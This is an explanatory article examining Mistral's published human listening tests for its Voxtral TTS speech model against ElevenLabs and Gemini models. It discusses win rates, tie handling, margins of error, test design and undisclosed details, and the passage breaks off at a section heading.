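# Voxtral TTS in human listening tests against ElevenLabs and Gemini speech models

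## What was compared, and what is a human preference test?

Voxtral TTS is a text-to-speech model that the French company Mistral released in March 2026. In Mistral's own blind test of voice cloning, listeners preferred it to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), the Mistral researchers who built the model, report that figure in *Voxtral TTS*. How impressive the figure is depends on what kind of model Flash v2.5 is and how much a listener's preference can show about a voice.

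### Voxtral TTS

Mistral's launch post, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), is dated 23 March, but SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) reported the release as that day's news on 26 March. Voxtral TTS was Mistral's first text-to-speech model and speaks nine languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic. It has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on a modern laptop. Mistral published the weights under a licence that rules out commercial use. It also sells access to the model at $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text.

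To copy a voice, a user supplies a short recording of the speaker, called a reference clip. Voxtral TTS can work from a clip as short as 3 seconds. In this process, called zero-shot voice cloning, the model imitates the speaker from the clip alone, with no further training on that person. Providers also offer ready-made voices, here called flagship voices, for users who don't need to imitate a particular person. In Voxtral TTS, cloned and flagship voices work in much the same way, because a flagship voice is also a reference clip, one that Mistral has chosen.

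The model builds speech one 80-millisecond frame at a time, using two networks. The larger one, with 3.4 billion parameters, takes the reference clip and the text and predicts one "semantic" token, a code that mostly captures what the speaker is saying. (Mistral trained these codes to align with the internal states of Whisper, a speech recognition model, which ties them to words.) A much smaller network then uses a technique called flow matching, refining random noise in eight steps into 36 values that carry the frame's acoustic detail. A decoder turns the token and these values into audio. Liu and colleagues also tried two other designs for generating the acoustic detail. Both worked reasonably well, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for its expressivity.

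### The three rivals as they stood in March 2026

Mistral tested its model against two products from ElevenLabs, which SiliconANGLE called the incumbent to beat, and one from Google.

ElevenLabs (2024) introduced its Flash models on 19 December 2024, so Flash v2.5 was fifteen months old when Mistral published its results. The announcement, *Meet Flash*, promotes the models' speed, giving a generation time of 75 milliseconds before any application or network delay. It recommends Flash for conversational voice agents, such as software that answers customer service calls. Flash v2.5 covers 32 languages. ElevenLabs acknowledged at launch that Flash has slightly lower quality and emotional depth than its slower Turbo models.

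ElevenLabs v3 is designed for expressive speech. Users write audio tags such as [excited] or [whispers] into the script, and the model changes its delivery at that point. In *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, ElevenLabs listed more than 70 languages and said the early version needed more careful prompting. It also said the model was not reliable or fast enough for live conversation and told users to stay with Turbo or Flash for that purpose.

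The finished version of v3 came out on 2 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *Eleven v3 Latest Release* (2026), seven weeks before Mistral's post. Reeve wrote in ElevenLabs' *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that test users preferred it to the alpha 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues write only "ElevenLabs v3", so it is unclear whether their listeners heard the alpha or the finished version.

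Google's entry was Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. Solovyev (2025), in *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities*, announced an updated version on 10 December 2025, with 24 languages and closer adherence to style instructions. Users write these instructions in ordinary language. Google's developer guide, *Speech generation (text-to-speech)*, includes a sample prompt for a spooky whisper. According to the guide, the model has 30 ready-made voices and accepts only text, so a user could not give it a reference clip. Mistral could therefore test it on flagship voices but not on cloning.

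Google Cloud's *Gemini-TTS* describes the Flash model as a low-latency option for cost-efficient everyday use. Google sold a separate Pro model for work where quality came first, but Mistral did not test against it. ElevenLabs and Google have since released newer models, Eleven v4 (ElevenLabs' *Choosing the right model*) and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*).

These models differ in how a user asks for an emotion, which Mistral calls steering. Explicit steering means telling the model which emotion to express. ElevenLabs v3 takes a tag and Gemini takes an instruction. Voxtral TTS accepts neither, so Liu and colleagues gave it a different reference clip, in which the same speaker expressed the intended emotion. Implicit steering means giving the model no hint beyond the text itself. For example, "This is the best day of my life!" should sound happy.

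### Why a fast model and an expressive model are different yardsticks

A developer often cannot swap one of these models for another, because some uses need speech much sooner than others. A voice agent on a support line has to start speaking almost at once, even if a slower model sounds better, because callers notice a pause of a second or two before each reply. An audiobook producer can wait. ElevenLabs' *How to choose the right model*, written before v4 existed, made the same distinction, recommending v3 for audiobooks and video narration and Flash for real-time conversation.

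Mistral also says latency and quality are in constant tension, and it built Voxtral TTS for the fast end of the market. It reports a model latency of 70 milliseconds for a 10-second reference clip and 500 characters of text. The ElevenLabs figure for Flash differs by 5 milliseconds, which is not a meaningful difference because each company did its own timing.

The headline 68.4% result is against only Flash v2.5, ElevenLabs' fast model. It supports a claim of better speech at similar speed, which is the comparison that matters to a company building voice agents. Claiming that Voxtral TTS sounded better than anything ElevenLabs sold at the time would require a comparison with v3. The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices* raised this caveat in its coverage of the launch, noting that ElevenLabs already had v3, a newer model.

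### How people judge speech by ear

Most published studies of synthetic speech use the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate one clip at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers average the ratings. The method comes from telephone engineering, and the usual reference for it is still ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a standard for testing how phone lines sound. Researchers who study voice cloning often add a similar five-point question about how alike two voices are.

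Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn reviewers that mean opinion scores from separate listening tests are not comparable, because the context of each test biases the ratings. If one study gives a system 4.2 and another gives its competitor 4.0, those scores don't show which system is better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that scores also saturate as synthetic speech improves. When every good system scores near the top of the scale, the average hides differences that a listener could still hear.

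In a preference test, the listener hears two versions of the same text and says which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Some researchers also ask how much better it is. In *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark study of text-to-speech systems, listeners compared pairs on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Either way, the listener doesn't have to decide what a "4" sounds like. Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, argue that people find relative judgments easier and make them more consistently, and that the results depend less on how the test was set up.

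Finkelstein and Clark (2023) provide some direct evidence for this in *MOS vs. AB*. They repeated both kinds of listening test at Google to see whether the results would hold up, and found that preference tests were the more reliable way to compare systems. With both methods, however, the standard errors, the usual measure of how far a result might be off by chance, were too small. Part of the reason is that the usual formulas treat every rating as independent, but one person rates many clips and several people rate the same clip, so a fussy listener or an awkward sentence affects many ratings.

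Not every study finds a large gap between the methods. In *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) tested opinion scores, paired choices and a best-and-worst format on the same set of older recordings, and concluded that all three were broadly equally valid. So a preference test is a sensible way for Mistral to compare two strong systems, but whether the result is trustworthy depends at least as much on the number of listeners, the texts and the voices.

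### What a win rate leaves out

Mistral reports its preference tests as win rates. A win rate is the share of untied comparisons that a system wins:

win rate = wins ÷ (wins + losses)

The 68.4% win rate excludes ties, so it means that Voxtral TTS won a little over two comparisons for every one it lost, not that listeners chose it 68.4% of the time. In a hypothetical test where a quarter of comparisons were ties, the same win rate would mean that Voxtral TTS won about 51% of all comparisons and Flash v2.5 about 24%. The win rate could also be 68.4% in a test with no ties, where listeners heard a difference every time.

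The figure also doesn't measure how strong the preference is. A system that is better in every pair gets 100%, whether it is slightly better or far better. The figure doesn't show whether either system is good, since one of two poor recordings can still win. It applies only to the two systems compared, so we can't infer anything about v3 or Gemini from the result against Flash v2.5.

An overall preference doesn't show why a listener chose one clip over another. In the cloning test, Liu and colleagues asked listeners to weigh likeness to the reference clip together with naturalness and expressivity, and published only the overall preference. A listener might pick a clip because it sounds more like the speaker or because it sounds more lifelike, and the published result doesn't separate the two. With flagship voices, the choice may also depend on the speaker. Cooper and colleagues caution that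 when two systems use different speakers, people may simply like one speaker more, whatever the quality of the synthesis. This is less of a problem in cloning tests, because both systems imitate the same person.

### Automatic measures, and why Mistral relied on listeners

Listeners are slow and expensive, so developers also score speech by computer. Mistral used three measures:

- **Word error rate (WER)** is the share of words that a transcription program gets wrong when it listens to the generated speech; lower is better.
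- **UTMOS**, which Mistral used in its second version, is a program that predicts the quality rating human listeners would give a recording.
- **The speaker similarity score** is a computed measure of how close a generated voice is to the reference clip. A program converts each recording into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, then calculates how well the two lists match. Higher is closer.

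Word error rate, speaker similarity and predicted ratings each capture something useful, but each has an obvious gap. A flat, robotic reading can have a perfect word error rate, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models drift towards a monotone when developers train them directly for transcription accuracy. They add that once a speaker similarity score passes a certain level, listeners get little from further gains. Cooper and colleagues object to calling predicted ratings opinion scores, because they aren't anyone's opinion.

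Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for using human listeners. They think automatic measures cannot capture naturalness and expressivity, especially whether a model can speak with a specific emotion. They found that UTMOS correlated only weakly with human preference and was poorly calibrated across languages. Mistral also argues for using native speakers, because what sounds natural depends on cultural differences and typical speaking patterns that non-native speakers may miss.

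One setting in Voxtral TTS controls how strongly the network that fills in the sound follows guidance from the larger network. As Liu and colleagues raised it during development, the automatic scores other than UTMOS improved almost without exception, but their listeners heard a problem. At high settings, the model followed the reference clip too closely and stopped reflecting the emotion in the text, so a happy sentence no longer sounded happy if the speaker in the clip had been calm. The team therefore chose a low setting.

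## How were the listening tests run, and how precise are they?

Mistral tested flagship voices and cloned voices separately, but Liu and colleagues describe one basic procedure for both. Listeners heard two versions of the same text, one from Voxtral TTS and one from a competing model, without knowing which was which. They could call one version "slightly better" or "much better", or call them "both good" or "both bad".

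The team first converted all the recordings, including the reference clips, to WAV files at 24 kHz (24,000 samples per second). Otherwise a listener might have preferred a version only because its file was crisper. Voxtral TTS produces audio at 24 kHz, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the page that accompanies the model's weights. A rival that supplied audio at a higher sample rate would have lost the extra detail. This was probably only a small disadvantage, because a 24 kHz file holds frequencies up to 12 kHz and most of the energy in speech lies well below that.

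Differences in loudness also affect how natural speech sounds, according to Cooper and colleagues, who advise researchers to even them out. Liu and colleagues don't mention doing this or say whether each model was played first equally often. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues took both precautions when they compared six commercial systems in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026). They set every recording to the same speech level and played each pair in both orders, to different listeners.

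### The texts, voices and listeners

For the flagship test, Mistral used 77 prompts (texts for the models to read aloud). Eleven were neutral and 66 (86%) had an expected emotion. Depending on the setting, the models either received a cue to the emotion or had to infer it from the text. The test therefore mostly measures emotional delivery, which makes it more useful to someone making audio drama than to a bank whose voice agent reads out balances.

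Mistral tested four of its voices: a British woman, a British man, an American man and a French woman. It paired each with a rival's flagship voice of the same gender and accent. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each pair. Voxtral TTS supports nine languages, but the flagship-voice results cover only English and French.

The cloning test covered all nine languages. For each language, Mistral took high-quality recordings of two recognised speakers, 18 people in all, and had Voxtral TTS and ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 imitate their voices. According to Mistral's launch post, three annotators judged each pair, as in the flagship test.

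Using well-known speakers helps listeners who know the voice notice when a clone is slightly off, but those listeners may be comparing the clone with the voice they remember instead of the reference clip. Recordings of a famous person are also more likely than recordings of a customer to be in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they checked for this, so the results may not carry over fully to unknown speakers.

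### One answer for several qualities

Mistral has given two different descriptions of what listeners were asked to judge in the cloning test. Its launch post lists naturalness, accent adherence and acoustic similarity to the reference. The paper's criteria include expressivity and leave out accent.

Whichever instructions the listeners received, they gave only one overall choice per pair, so the results can't be broken down into separate scores for naturalness, expressiveness and similarity. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes listening tests for generally failing to explain why listeners found one system better.

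The uncertainty about accent could affect the result, because small changes in instructions can create or remove a preference. *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025) tried six versions of a listening test on speech with an Edinburgh accent. Listeners showed no preference between the systems in the two simplest versions, but favoured one when they were given a transcript. In the most effective version, which also asked them to highlight differences in accent, they chose that system 64.1% of the time (±6.7 points).

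Girard and colleagues found that the wording of the question also matters. They played the same recordings to all their listeners, but asked half which customer-service agent sounded more like a real person and the other half which agent they would prefer to talk to. A system from the company Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system on the first question and 49% on the second. Mistral's listeners had to weigh several qualities in one answer, and Mistral hasn't published the exact question.

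### What happens to the ties

Liu and colleagues leave ties out of their win rates. Their figure for flagship voices against Flash v2.5, with no emotional cue beyond the text, is 58.3%. Imagine that 100 trials produced this figure:

| Answer | Trials |
|---|---|
| Voxtral TTS better | 35 |
| Flash v2.5 better | 25 |
| Tie | 40 |

Listeners chose Voxtral TTS in 35% of trials, chose the competing model in 25%, and called a tie in the other 40%. The win rate leaves out ties, so it is 35 ÷ (35 + 25), or 58.3%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would give 55%.

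Excluding ties raised the winner's share from 63.3% to about 86% in *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), where listeners compared two methods of selecting speech to fit a user's request. Listeners preferred the other method in 9.9% of judgments and heard no difference in 26.8%. The paper reports this full breakdown alongside the 86% figure.

Mistral's win rates leave out some of what listeners reported. They exclude "both good" and "both bad" answers, although these are opposite judgments of whether a product is fit to use. They also count "much better" and "slightly better" the same, so a model that narrowly wins many pairs and badly loses a few could still have a high win rate.

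Ties may not have been spread evenly across languages. Liu and colleagues call the overall cloning figure of 68.4% a micro-average, meaning they pooled the votes from all nine languages before calculating it. A plain average of the nine language results is 67.6%. The two would be equal if every language had supplied the same number of untied votes, so some languages must have counted for more, and on balance Voxtral TTS did well in those languages. Ties are a likely reason, since listeners who hear a clear difference declare fewer of them, but unequal numbers of trials would have the same effect. The gap is under one percentage point, so it matters little to the overall result.

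### How large is the margin of error?

Even a well-designed test would give a slightly different win rate if Mistral repeated it with new votes. The usual estimate of this chance variation is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the win rate as a fraction and n is the number of untied votes. The factor of 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that if researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Cooper and colleagues also recommend an exact version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives nearly the same answer for tests of this size.

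Mistral published no vote counts or margins, so n is a guess. Its description of the flagship test has two natural readings. If listeners heard each of the 77 prompts in only one voice, three annotators would have cast 77 × 3 = 231 votes in the comparison with each rival. With p at 0.583, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.583 × 0.417 / 231) ≈ 0.064, or about 6.4 points either way. If listeners heard every prompt in all four voices, there would be 77 × 4 × 3 = 924 votes per comparison, and the margin would shrink to about 3.2 points.

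Liu and colleagues mention the 77 prompts while describing the two tests together, so it is unclear whether the cloning test used all of them. If we cautiously assume 60 prompts per language, with one pair per prompt and three annotators, there would be 180 votes per language. The margin of error would then be about 7.3 points for a result near 50%, where margins are widest.

All these figures assume that nobody called a tie. The table also gives the margins if 40% of votes were ties.

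| Assumed test | Votes | Margin, no ties | Margin, 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, each prompt in one voice | 231 | ±6.4 | ±8.2 |
| Flagship, each prompt in four voices | 924 | ±3.2 | ±4.1 |
| Cloning in one language, each prompt with one speaker | 180 | ±7.3 | ±9.4 |
| Cloning in one language, each prompt with both speakers | 360 | ±5.2 | ±6.7 |
| Cloning in nine languages, each prompt with one speaker | 1,620 | ±2.3 | ±2.9 |

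The overall cloning result of 68.4% is clearly above 50% under any of these assumptions. The flagship result of 58.3% is less certain. With 924 votes and no ties, the interval runs from 55.1% to 61.5%, which is a clear but modest lead. With 231 votes and 40% ties, it runs from 50.1% to 66.5%, so its lower end is barely above 50%.

The published percentages put a lower limit on the number of votes. Mistral reports 49.4% for Dutch, and the smallest number of untied votes that can produce that figure is 77, with 38 wins. This fits the assumption of 180 votes, as long as no more than 57% of them were ties. With only 77 untied votes, the margin of error would be 11 percentage points either way, so the Dutch result would be compatible with anything from a clear loss to a clear win.

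These margins also bear on Mistral's claim of parity with ElevenLabs v3, which rests partly on a 51.0% win rate in the test where the models received an emotional cue. With 231 untied votes, the true figure could plausibly lie between 44.6% and 57.4%. A test can fail to find a difference because it is too small. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a study of how to save computation in speech models without listeners noticing, makes this point about its own pilot. It proposes that a future test first define how large a difference would matter in practice, then check whether the whole interval falls below that limit. Mistral describes no such limit, so "no clear difference found" would be a safer description than parity.

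### Why the true margins are probably wider

The formula assumes the votes are independent, the same assumption that made the standard errors too small in Finkelstein and Clark's tests. Mistral's votes came in groups, because three people judged each pair, each person probably judged many pairs, and every cloning result comes from two speakers per language.

One annotator's taste can influence dozens of votes if it stays the same throughout a test. *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a benchmark study of Chinese synthetic speech, found that individual raters consistently leaned towards or against particular models, typically by 0.108 on the study's scale. The average scores of two systems, MiniMax-Speech and Step-Audio, differed by 0.101, so one rater's bias could easily be as large as the difference between two products.

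A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effect of correlation between one annotator's votes. If each annotator casts m votes with correlation r, the margin is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1) × r). For one language in the cloning test, with the same three annotators judging all 60 pairs, a small correlation of 0.05 would give a factor of √(1 + 59 × 0.05), or about 2. The margin for that language would rise from 7.3 points to about 14.5, and a win rate of 60% would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

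The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, since Mistral has released nothing from which to estimate the real one. With that correlation, the margin of error for the overall 68.4% would grow to about 5 points, which still leaves Voxtral TTS well ahead. The overall result can therefore hold even with a good deal of this kind of error, but results for single languages may not.

Grouping can widen or narrow the interval. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* includes some intervals that allow for repeated requests and others that allow for repeated listeners. For loudness judgments, the simple formula gives a margin of about 7.7 points, compared with about 9.5 after allowing for repeated listeners. For speaking rate, both of the paper's intervals were narrower than the simple one. With only 45 requests, estimates of the grouping effect are rough. The simple margin is best read as an optimistic starting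 point.

More votes from the same people do little to fix the problem, because each person's votes mostly reflect the same tastes. New listeners, sentences and voices help more. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, measured how many raters and sentences were needed for a stable ranking. Ranking seven systems took about 100 raters. It took about 500 different sentences to rank three systems and about 1,000 to rank five or seven. Mistral's test did not need to be as big, because detecting a large lead between two systems is easier than ranking several reliably. Still, 77 prompts and three annotators per pair are few by comparison.

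The choice of voices may be the largest problem. Girard and colleagues tested eight voices from each of six systems to separate the quality of a system from the appeal of a particular voice. The variation between voices of the same system was about three-quarters as large as the variation between systems. On human-likeness, Google's eight voices scored almost the same, while Deepgram's scores were far apart.

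Mistral's flagship test uses four Voxtral TTS voices, only one for each combination of accent and gender. The result could have changed if Mistral had picked a different American male voice from ElevenLabs' catalogue, and the formula for the margin doesn't account for that. Even in the cloning test, one model may happen to suit a particular speaker better than the other does, and with two speakers per language, that speaker supplies about half the evidence for that language.

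Researchers can allow for repeated listeners, texts and voices in several ways. Girard and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates each system's strength while allowing for differences between listeners, voices and individual recordings. *SpeechSplice* (2026), a study of pronunciation control, grouped votes by test item when calculating the uncertainty. For Chinese, that calculation broke down because every vote went to the same system, so the study counted one majority verdict for each of the 50 items instead. Mistral could do a similar analysis with the votes it already has.

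### Two sets of published figures

Two published versions of Mistral's results give different figures. VentureBeat, which interviewed Mistral's vice president of science for its launch coverage, reported that listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to Flash v2.5 in 62.8% of cases for flagship voices and 69.9% for customised voices. Liu and colleagues report 58.3% and 68.4% in the paper.

| Test against Flash v2.5 | Launch coverage | Paper | Difference |
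|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship voices | 62.8% | 58.3% | 4.5 points |
| Cloned voices | 69.9% | 68.4% | 1.5 points |

Neither Mistral's launch post nor the paper explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that the press received figures from an earlier version of the test or the model. VentureBeat also reported a delay of 90 milliseconds and generation at about six times real-time speed, while the final figures in the launch post are 70 milliseconds and about 9.7 times. VentureBeat's speed figures match those in what seems to be an unfinished draft of the launch post, which has "XXX" in place of the price. This links the press coverage to older speed figures, but the draft contains no win rates, so it doesn't show where the 62.8% and 69.9% came from.

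Another possibility is that the launch figures were counted differently, but the obvious methods don't reproduce them. Averaging the paper's nine language results equally gives 67.6% for cloning, which is further from the 69.9% VentureBeat reported than the pooled 68.4% is. Counting the majority verdict of three annotators, instead of each vote, would push win rates away from 50%. If the three voted independently, 58.3% would become about 62%, close to the figure in the launch coverage, but 68.4% would become about 76%, far above 69.9%.

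The two versions of the cloning result differ by 1.5 points, which is well within the uncertainty, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more for flagship voices, where 62.8% would be a solid lead and 58.3% may be a narrow one. The paper's figures are better to use because the paper describes the test and its figures are less flattering.

### What Mistral has not disclosed

Cooper and colleagues say any report of a listening test should contain basic facts such as the number of listeners, the number of recordings per system, the number of ratings per recording, the question, and the statistical test. Of these, Liu and colleagues clearly give only the number of ratings, and only for the flagship test. The launch post gives the number of ratings for the cloning test. Liu and colleagues give the number of prompts but not the number of recordings, and the answer options but not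 the exact question. They report no statistical test.

Several other details would help an outsider judge or repeat the work:

- Mistral hasn't said how it recruited and paid the annotators, whether they wore headphones, or whether it screened out careless ones. It is also unclear whether they were outside contractors or Mistral employees. The survey of speech generation treats developers as biased listeners, so this could matter even in a blind test, if staff recognised the sound of their own model.
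- The numbers of wins, losses and ties are missing for every comparison. Publishing them would cost Mistral almost nothing and would settle most of the guesswork about margins.
- The test recordings and the full set of prompts are not public. The launch post has a side-by-side demonstration with a Mistral employee's voice, but it labels the competing versions only "Provider 1" and "Provider 2".
- Mistral hasn't named the 18 speakers or given the length of their reference clips. It also hasn't identified the rivals' flagship voices.
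- The model settings in the tests are unknown, for Voxtral TTS as well as its rivals. Liu and colleagues describe the defaults they settled on for Voxtral TTS, without saying that the listening tests used them. Nor do they say whether each model had one attempt at a prompt or the team picked the best of several.

Other papers do report how they recruited and paid their listeners. Girard and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States through the website Prolific, paid them $3.33 for about 20 minutes, and put four attention checks in each session. They report 13,649 judgments from 455 listeners in their comparison of the six systems. *SpeechSplice* describes its recruitment, payment and quality controls in an appendix, which also includes the full instructions to participants.

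Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* advises readers to treat the results as company-reported performance, not independent validation. Slator also notes that the downloadable version of Voxtral TTS works only with fixed voices (20, according to the model's download page) and that Mistral offers voice cloning only through its own platform. An outside team could test the fixed voices on its own computers but would need Mistral's service to repeat the cloning test. According to its documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, Mistral deprecated the model on 31 October 2026 and now directs new users to its successor, Voxtral Mini TTS 3.

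## Whose standard voices did listeners prefer, and who conveyed emotion better?

In Mistral's tests, listeners preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS to Voxtral TTS by a wide margin, whether or not the models received a cue to the emotion. Voxtral TTS did better against ElevenLabs. It matched v3 when both models had a cue, and beat both v3 and Flash v2.5 when there was none. Liu and colleagues' paper, *Voxtral TTS*, gives only the win rates of Voxtral TTS, so the last column below is the remaining share of untied comparisons, which the rival won.

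| Setting | Rival | Voxtral TTS win rate | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | ElevenLabs v3 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Explicit steering | Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| Implicit steering | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Implicit steering | ElevenLabs v3 | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Implicit steering | Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 62.9% |

With explicit steering, Gemini won about nine comparisons against Voxtral TTS for every five it lost. Voxtral TTS did best against ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, winning about seven comparisons for every five it lost.

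Liu and colleagues left Flash v2.5 out of the explicit half of the test and give no reason. ElevenLabs introduced audio tags with v3, so Mistral probably had no comparable way to steer Flash.

### One line of text under each setting

Take the line "This is the best day of my life!", which Liu and colleagues use as an example, and suppose the intended emotion is excitement. In the explicit setting, each model received that cue in a different form:

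- **Gemini** received the text and a written instruction. The paper's sample instruction is "Speak in an angry tone", so here it would be something like "Speak in an excited tone".
- **ElevenLabs v3** received the emotion as a tag in square brackets. The paper cites a guide by Morrison, in *Eleven v3 Audio Tags*, where [excited] is one of the common tags and usually sits in front of the words it applies to.
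- **Voxtral TTS** received the plain text and a different reference clip, in which the same speaker already sounded excited.

Voxtral TTS receives the reference clip before the text and produces speech that continues in the clip's manner, including any excitement. Mistral calls this "voice-as-an-instruction" on its documentation page *Text to Speech* and says the output follows the clip's intonation, rhythm and emotion.

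In the implicit setting, Gemini and ElevenLabs v3 received the line with no cue to the emotion. Voxtral TTS needs a reference clip to generate speech, so Mistral gave it a neutral one.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether listeners knew which emotion Mistral intended. A listener who didn't know might have picked the more pleasant reading over the more fitting one, especially when the words could suit several moods. In a benchmark from the voice AI company Hume AI, raters saw the requested emotion or style whenever they needed it to judge the recording (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*).

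### Is an emotional recording a fair match for a tag?

There is a good case for testing the models this way, because a customer wants finished speech and would normally produce it by whatever method the provider recommends. Without the emotional clip, Voxtral TTS would have had no way to control emotion. A clip can also convey things that are hard to put into an instruction, such as how a particular person sounds when trying not to laugh.

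A recording holds far more information than a one-word tag. Given the tag [excited], v3 has to determine how much faster, higher and louder the speaker should become. An excited clip of the right speaker already contains these changes, and Voxtral TTS only has to carry them over to new words. The 51.0% result therefore compares v3 following a brief instruction with Voxtral TTS imitating a human performance.

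Someone also has to record that performance. A producer with ten characters and six emotions would need sixty clips for Voxtral TTS, while an ElevenLabs v3 user would type emotion tags. Mistral's speech generation guide describes supplying a voice as either a saved voice or a one-off clip, and includes no setting for emotion.

People who download the weights have even less control, because the downloadable version cannot take a reference clip. According to the Voxtral guide for SGLang-Omni, a program for running such models, the default preset is "cheerful_female". The mood comes with the preset, so a user who wants a different mood has to find another preset, which may have a different speaker.

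Tags can also change the emotion partway through a passage, which Mistral's test probably didn't measure. In Morrison's example, the speaker starts out tired, sighs, and then turns nervous within a few sentences. Mistral assigned one expected emotion to each emotional prompt, so v3 had little opportunity to show such a change. With Voxtral TTS, a producer could generate each part from a different clip and join them, but this takes more work and the join may be audible.

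It is also unclear how much effort Mistral put into using the rivals' controls. Its sample instruction for Gemini is five words long, although Google Cloud says users can direct style, accent, pace and emotion. More careful use of the controls might have improved both rivals' performances and widened the lead Gemini already had.

The companies' speech controls have become more similar since March. Mistral's *Voice* lists 34 emotion tags and 2 pace tags for the successor to the tested model, and Mistral's *Voxtral 3* introduces voices that adjust their emotion, pace and emphasis to the conversation. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* shows how a developer can set the style of Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS to "cheerful and friendly". Someone repeating the explicit test today could give every model much the same written directions.

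The new comparison might turn out differently, since ElevenLabs has also replaced v3. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) report that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind tests. Like Mistral's March results, this figure comes from the company that makes the model.

### When the model has only the text

The implicit setting is the fairer comparison because every model has to infer the delivery from the same text. Voxtral TTS may have been at a slight disadvantage, since its neutral clip could have made its delivery calmer, a problem that Mistral's listeners had noticed at high guidance settings.

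Gemini may have received some direction even in this setting. Mistral matched the voices by accent, and Google Cloud says users can control accent with a written prompt, so Mistral may have asked Gemini for a British accent, for example. Liu and colleagues rule out only emotion labels and instructions, and they don't explain how they obtained matching accents. Still, a request for an accent seems unlikely to account for a 26-point lead.

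Treating the models equally also meant leaving v3's tags unused. ElevenLabs designed v3 for tagged scripts, and someone who chose it for an audiobook would presumably use tags. The 55.4% result shows how the two models compare on untagged scripts. This is realistic for a voice agent, which speaks replies that a language model has just written, though a developer could have the language model write the tags too.

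Mistral's sample line, "This is the best day of my life!", is also easy to interpret, since few people would read it as anything but happy unless they suspected sarcasm. Ayllon and colleagues offer a harder example, "I'm fine", which can express reassurance, irritation or distress depending on how someone says it. Their benchmark has separate tasks for sarcasm and subtext. Mistral hasn't released its 66 emotional prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many were difficult. If most resembled the sample, the implicit results show how well the models convey an obvious emotion but are weak evidence of how they handle ambiguous lines.

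Obvious emotions are probably easier to judge, too. Ayllon and colleagues compared AI judges' ratings with people's. For expressive speech, the average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when they left out the tasks in which the text or an instruction made the emotion clear. They think AI and human judges agreed more on the clear cases because those recordings plainly either expressed the emotion or didn't.

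### Which of the differences are real?

Mistral hasn't published its vote counts, but we can work out how many untied votes each result would need before an even split fell outside its 95% margin. Rearranging the usual margin formula gives:

votes needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − 0.5)²

As before, p is the win rate as a fraction.

| Result for Voxtral TTS | Untied votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51.0% against v3, explicit | about 9,600 |
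| 55.4% against v3, implicit | about 330 |
| 58.3% against Flash v2.5, implicit | about 140 |
| 37.1% against Gemini, implicit | about 55 |
| 35.4% against Gemini, explicit | about 40 |

The two natural readings of Mistral's test design imply 231 or 924 votes per comparison, less any ties. Both are far below the 9,600 needed to distinguish the 51.0% result from an even split. The 55.4% result would establish a lead with 924 votes, even if 40% of them were ties, but not with 231.

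Voxtral's losses to Gemini are clear under either reading, and would remain so even with a fair amount of correlation between votes. If each annotator's personal tastes doubled the margins of error, the votes needed would quadruple, to about 165 for the explicit result and 215 for the implicit one. Only the smaller test with many ties would have too few votes. With the same correction, the 55.4% result would need about 1,300 votes, more than Mistral could have collected under either reading.

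The fall from 55.4% to 51.0% could be due to chance. The gap is 4.4 points, and the margin of error on the difference between two such results is about 4.5 points even with 924 votes in each, if we treat the two tests as independent. Even a real fall would not measure how much the tags helped v3, because Voxtral TTS gained an emotional clip when v3 gained a tag. It would show only that the tag helped v3 more than the clip helped Voxtral TTS.

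Liu and colleagues also write that v3 did better than Flash v2.5 with human listeners, particularly with emotion steering. Their published results support this only weakly. The paper doesn't compare the two ElevenLabs models directly or include Flash in the explicit setting. In the implicit setting, v3 won 44.6% of its comparisons with Voxtral TTS and Flash won 41.7%, a difference of 2.9 points that could easily be due to chance. Mistral may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published.

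### "Superior naturalness" and "parity"

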